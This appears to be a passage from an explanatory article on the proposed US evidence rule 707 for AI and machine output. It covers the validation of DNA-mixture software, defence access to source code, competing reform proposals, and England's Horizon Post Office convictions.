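Even under this version, the expert might persuade the judge and never appear before the jury. The draft note acknowledges concern about the lack of cross-examination and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a machine is right. Such a warning can make jurors more cautious, but it gives them no information about the particular system.

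### The October 2026 meeting

The committee planned to discuss the redraft at a symposium with one panel of AI specialists and one of trial lawyers. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) gives the committee's meeting date as 15 October. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, urged the committee to ask whether a party could properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine.

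The symposium was also due to cover deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings that a party presents as genuine. The day after the meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about them. Rule 707 deals with output that everyone agrees came from a machine, so deepfakes are a separate problem.

Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, which cites the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee usually attaches its draft minutes to its report to the parent committee, which next meets on 5 January 2027. Whatever those minutes contain, federal courts will have no such rule for some time. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the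 earliest date for any version more than three years away.

### Putting DNA software through the expert test

Software that interprets mixed DNA shows what the four requirements could mean in practice. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people. Their genetic markers overlap, and some do not register at all if a person left very little DNA. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele compare two explanations of the results:

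likelihood ratio = probability of the results if the suspect contributed / probability of the results if an unknown person contributed instead

The designers of these programs can describe the statistical model, so the programs are opaque mostly because of trade secrecy and the amount of code. A neural network would be harder to assess.

The first requirement is that the evidence must help the jury. The odds that the suspect's DNA is on the gun are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before the test, but it is easy to mistake a ratio of 1,000 for odds of 1,000 to 1. If 100,000 other people could equally well have left the DNA, the odds before the test were 1 to 100,000, and the result raises them to 1 to 100, so the suspect is still probably not the source. This would be a good reason to have an expert in the courtroom even if the software never made a mistake.

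The second requirement, sufficient facts or data, applies to both the sample and the information the program relies on. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found adequate evidence for DNA-mixture programs only when the mixture contained DNA from up to three people and the person of interest contributed at least 20% of it. The program also needs figures for how common each genetic marker is in the relevant population.

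For a system that learns from examples, the draft note to Rule 707 suggests asking whether the training data represent the population in the case. This matters for face recognition because in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others. An average error rate would have been a poor guide to the risk of a false match for a defendant from one of those groups.

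Error rates are relevant to the requirement of reliable principles and methods. One can check a program's likelihood ratios without reading its code. Among people who did not contribute to a DNA sample, no more than one in 1,000 should get a ratio of at least 1,000. The ratio is the probability of a DNA result if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. Multiplying the ratio by the second probability therefore gives the first, and the first adds up to no more than 1 across all possible results. This means the average ratio among people who did not contribute should be no more than 1, and it would be higher if more than one in 1,000 of them got a ratio of at least 1,000.

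A laboratory can compare DNA mixtures with 100,000 people known not to have contributed. If the program's likelihood ratios are right, no more than about 100 of these people should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. But checking a ratio of ten billion this way would take tens of billions of comparisons, so the huge ratios that juries sometimes hear rest much more on the statistical model than on tests.

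In the largest published validation of STRmix, Bright and colleagues (2018) combined results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 DNA mixtures of three to six people. The program's likelihood ratios distinguished contributors from other people less well when there was little DNA or there were many contributors. This is partly reassuring, because an analyst would also recognise those samples as hard. But the researchers included the program's developers. In a 2021 draft review, NIST found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable the interpretation of DNA mixtures was.

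A large study can also include too few relevant tests. Suppose only 30 of the 2,825 mixtures resembled the swab in a particular case, and the program made no errors on them. Its true error rate on such samples could still be nearly 10%, because a program with that rate would get all 30 right about 5% of the time. Under the draft note to Rule 707, courts would rightly consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case.

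The fourth requirement is that the method be applied reliably to the case. In 2016 a New York judge excluded STRmix results from the murder trial of Oral Nicholas Hillary because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program. General studies of a program cannot show that a laboratory has set it up properly for its own equipment.

Two validated programs can also give very different answers. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (William Thompson, 2023) describes a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele both supported the explanation that the suspect had not contributed DNA. The ratio in favour of that explanation was 24 from STRmix and at least 1.2 million from TrueAllele, which is at least 50,000 times as large. Someone who had seen only one report would not have known how much the result depended on the choice of software.

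### Access to the code and to the program

Reading a program's code sometimes reveals faults that validation studies miss. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni, now a member of the evidence committee, gave a defence expert access to the code of New York City's own DNA program. The expert found a function the laboratory had not disclosed, which dropped some data from the calculation. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence in *State v. Pickett* be given access to TrueAllele's code. That program has about 170,000 lines, which would take one person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

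Most defendants would benefit more from being able to run the program. An expert could change the assumed number of contributors from three to four and see whether the ratio fell sharply, or replace the suspect's profile with those of a thousand strangers. In one respect this is better than cross-examination, because an expert can remove the suspect from a face-recognition database and repeat the search, while a lawyer cannot make a human witness forget the suspect's face and look at the photograph again.

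The redrafted note to Rule 707 recognises the value of such tests. It suggests that judges consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators can access the system, for example through research licences, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. Reproduction may be impossible if the supplier has updated the program without keeping a copy of the old version.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a calculation of damages but could not remember what he had typed or say how Copilot worked. The judge tested Copilot's consistency by asking it the same investment question on three computers, and got about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but even identical answers could all have been wrong. The expert's inability to show where his own figure came from was the more serious problem.

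The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and received the reply that experts should check them. That was sound advice, but it was not evidence of whether the calculation was reliable, because a model's statements about itself can be as unreliable as the reasons it gives for its answers.

In another case, from 2025, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who could not explain how a tool had scored the importance of patents. The committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, sees such rulings as proof that judges can apply Rule 702 to AI. The rulings show that judges will exclude experts who know almost nothing about their tools, but it would be harder to rule on an expert who had thorough test results for a neural network that nobody could explain.

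Legal scholars, like philosophers, disagree about whether a good record is enough when nobody can trace a network's reasoning. The agenda book quotes Jurs and DeVito (2024), who argue that such a network should fail because *Daubert* requires judges to assess the method and not just the results. Feigenson and Carney (2025) would accept satisfactory independent testing in place of traceable reasoning, but they say tests good enough for court do not yet seem to exist for generative AI.

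Under the draft note, a judge should usually find that a party has not shown a process to be reliable if nobody can explain it, but an expert can overcome this by describing the training and presenting studies that show a low error rate. This is sensible provided the studies cover cases like the one in court.

### Four proposals for machine evidence

The best argument for applying the expert rules to machine evidence is that a party should not be able to avoid scrutiny by submitting a machine's output without an expert. A damages estimate needs the same support whether an economist presents it or an office assistant prints it out. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707 for this reason in February 2026, noting that AI output often works like expert testimony. Judges also have decades of experience applying Rule 702.

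Opponents of the published draft replied that it might have the opposite effect. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the draft would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Parties who now assume they need an expert might read the rule as permission to do without one. The redraft largely addresses this objection by normally requiring an expert.

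Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The officer could then repeat what ChatGPT said only if an exception applied, just as with a neighbour's statement. This fills the gap directly, and lawyers already know how to object to hearsay during a trial. Bellin stresses that the change would not exclude all AI statements, because the hearsay rules already separate statements that courts should admit from those they should exclude.

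Some hearsay exceptions would work poorly for machine statements. The exception for excited utterances admits what people say in shock, on the theory that they have had no time to invent a lie, but speed is no sign of honesty in a program. The business records exception has a similar weakness, since a company may routinely keep a program's output and rely on it for years without learning how often it is wrong. Judges would still need something like Rule 702 to decide whether a machine's statement was trustworthy.

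Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, has long argued for standards designed for machines. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth compared the weaknesses of human witnesses with "black box" dangers in machines, such as faulty design, wrong inputs and ambiguous output. Roth's proposed remedies include access to the machine before trial and disclosure of its earlier results. These remedies target machine errors, such as coding mistakes, that an oath does not address.

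A witness at the committee's January 2026 hearing made a similar point, objecting that readers would have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee's reporter answered that separate standards would cause trouble whenever an expert relied on AI, because the judge would have to apply one to the expert and another to the program.

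The two sides have since moved closer. The redraft keeps the four requirements for experts, but its note adds questions about training data, records, independent evaluation and access. Roth told the May meeting that the revised versions dealt well with public comments. Roth also said that admitting AI analysis without the scrutiny Rule 702 requires was untenable.

The US Justice Department opposes a new rule. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it said the rule was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". The department told the committee that judges can already demand an expert when they need one. It also feared that a broad definition of AI would lead to disputes about technology that courts have long accepted. In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), one lawyer called the premise flawed because AI output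 is neither testimony nor human opinion.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said at the same meeting that such evidence was already appearing in criminal cases. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships. Roth said that under the current rules, a judge could admit the AI tool's analysis through a witness with no expertise.

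The Justice Department and the defenders disagree about how often courts admit AI conclusions without an expert, which could be checked. The only survey the committee had does not answer this, because it did not cover output that both sides agree came from a machine. It found only that 15 of 931 federal judges had reported a deepfake challenge. Counting the cases in which courts admit AI conclusions without an expert might help the committee more than another definition of AI.

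### England and the Horizon convictions

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. From 1984, a statute required a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it burdensome. The Commission accepted that most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by people entering wrong data.

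This assumption about how computers fail was wrong for Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office introduced in 1999. Faults in Horizon could create shortfalls in a branch's accounts that looked just like theft or careless bookkeeping. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, most of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

In theory, accused branch managers could overturn the presumption with evidence of a fault. But they saw only their own branch's figures, while the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the error records. As a result, the managers usually had no evidence to show the court beyond their own word that the computer was wrong.

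Expert testimony did not solve this problem in the case of Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey and went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Both sides had experts, and her lawyers cross-examined a Fujitsu engineer. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that the engineer had not disclosed faults he knew about. The expert testimony would have formally satisfied a rule like the redrafted Rule 707, but the defence could not ask about faults it had no way of knowing about.

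A low overall error rate would not have protected Misra either. Suppose 10,000 branches produce monthly accounts for 15 years, or 1.8 million accounts, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 5,000. The system is right 99.98% of the time but still produces 360 false shortfalls. If theft causes another 360, half of the managers with a shortfall are innocent. Prosecutors select accounts that show a shortfall, so the relevant error rate is the share of shortfalls that are false.

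Courts began to overturn the convictions after a group of branch managers sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, because separate appeals would have taken years.

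In January 2025, after the convictions had been overturned, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry suggested excluding routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, which raises the same problem of definition that the American committee faced with "simple scientific instruments". The presumption still applied when the call for evidence closed that April.

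Simply reversing the presumption that computers work correctly would bring back something like the 1984 rule, which a party could often satisfy with a certificate or a witness saying the computer had been working normally. Misra's lawyers needed the error records from other branches, where the same faults had already appeared.
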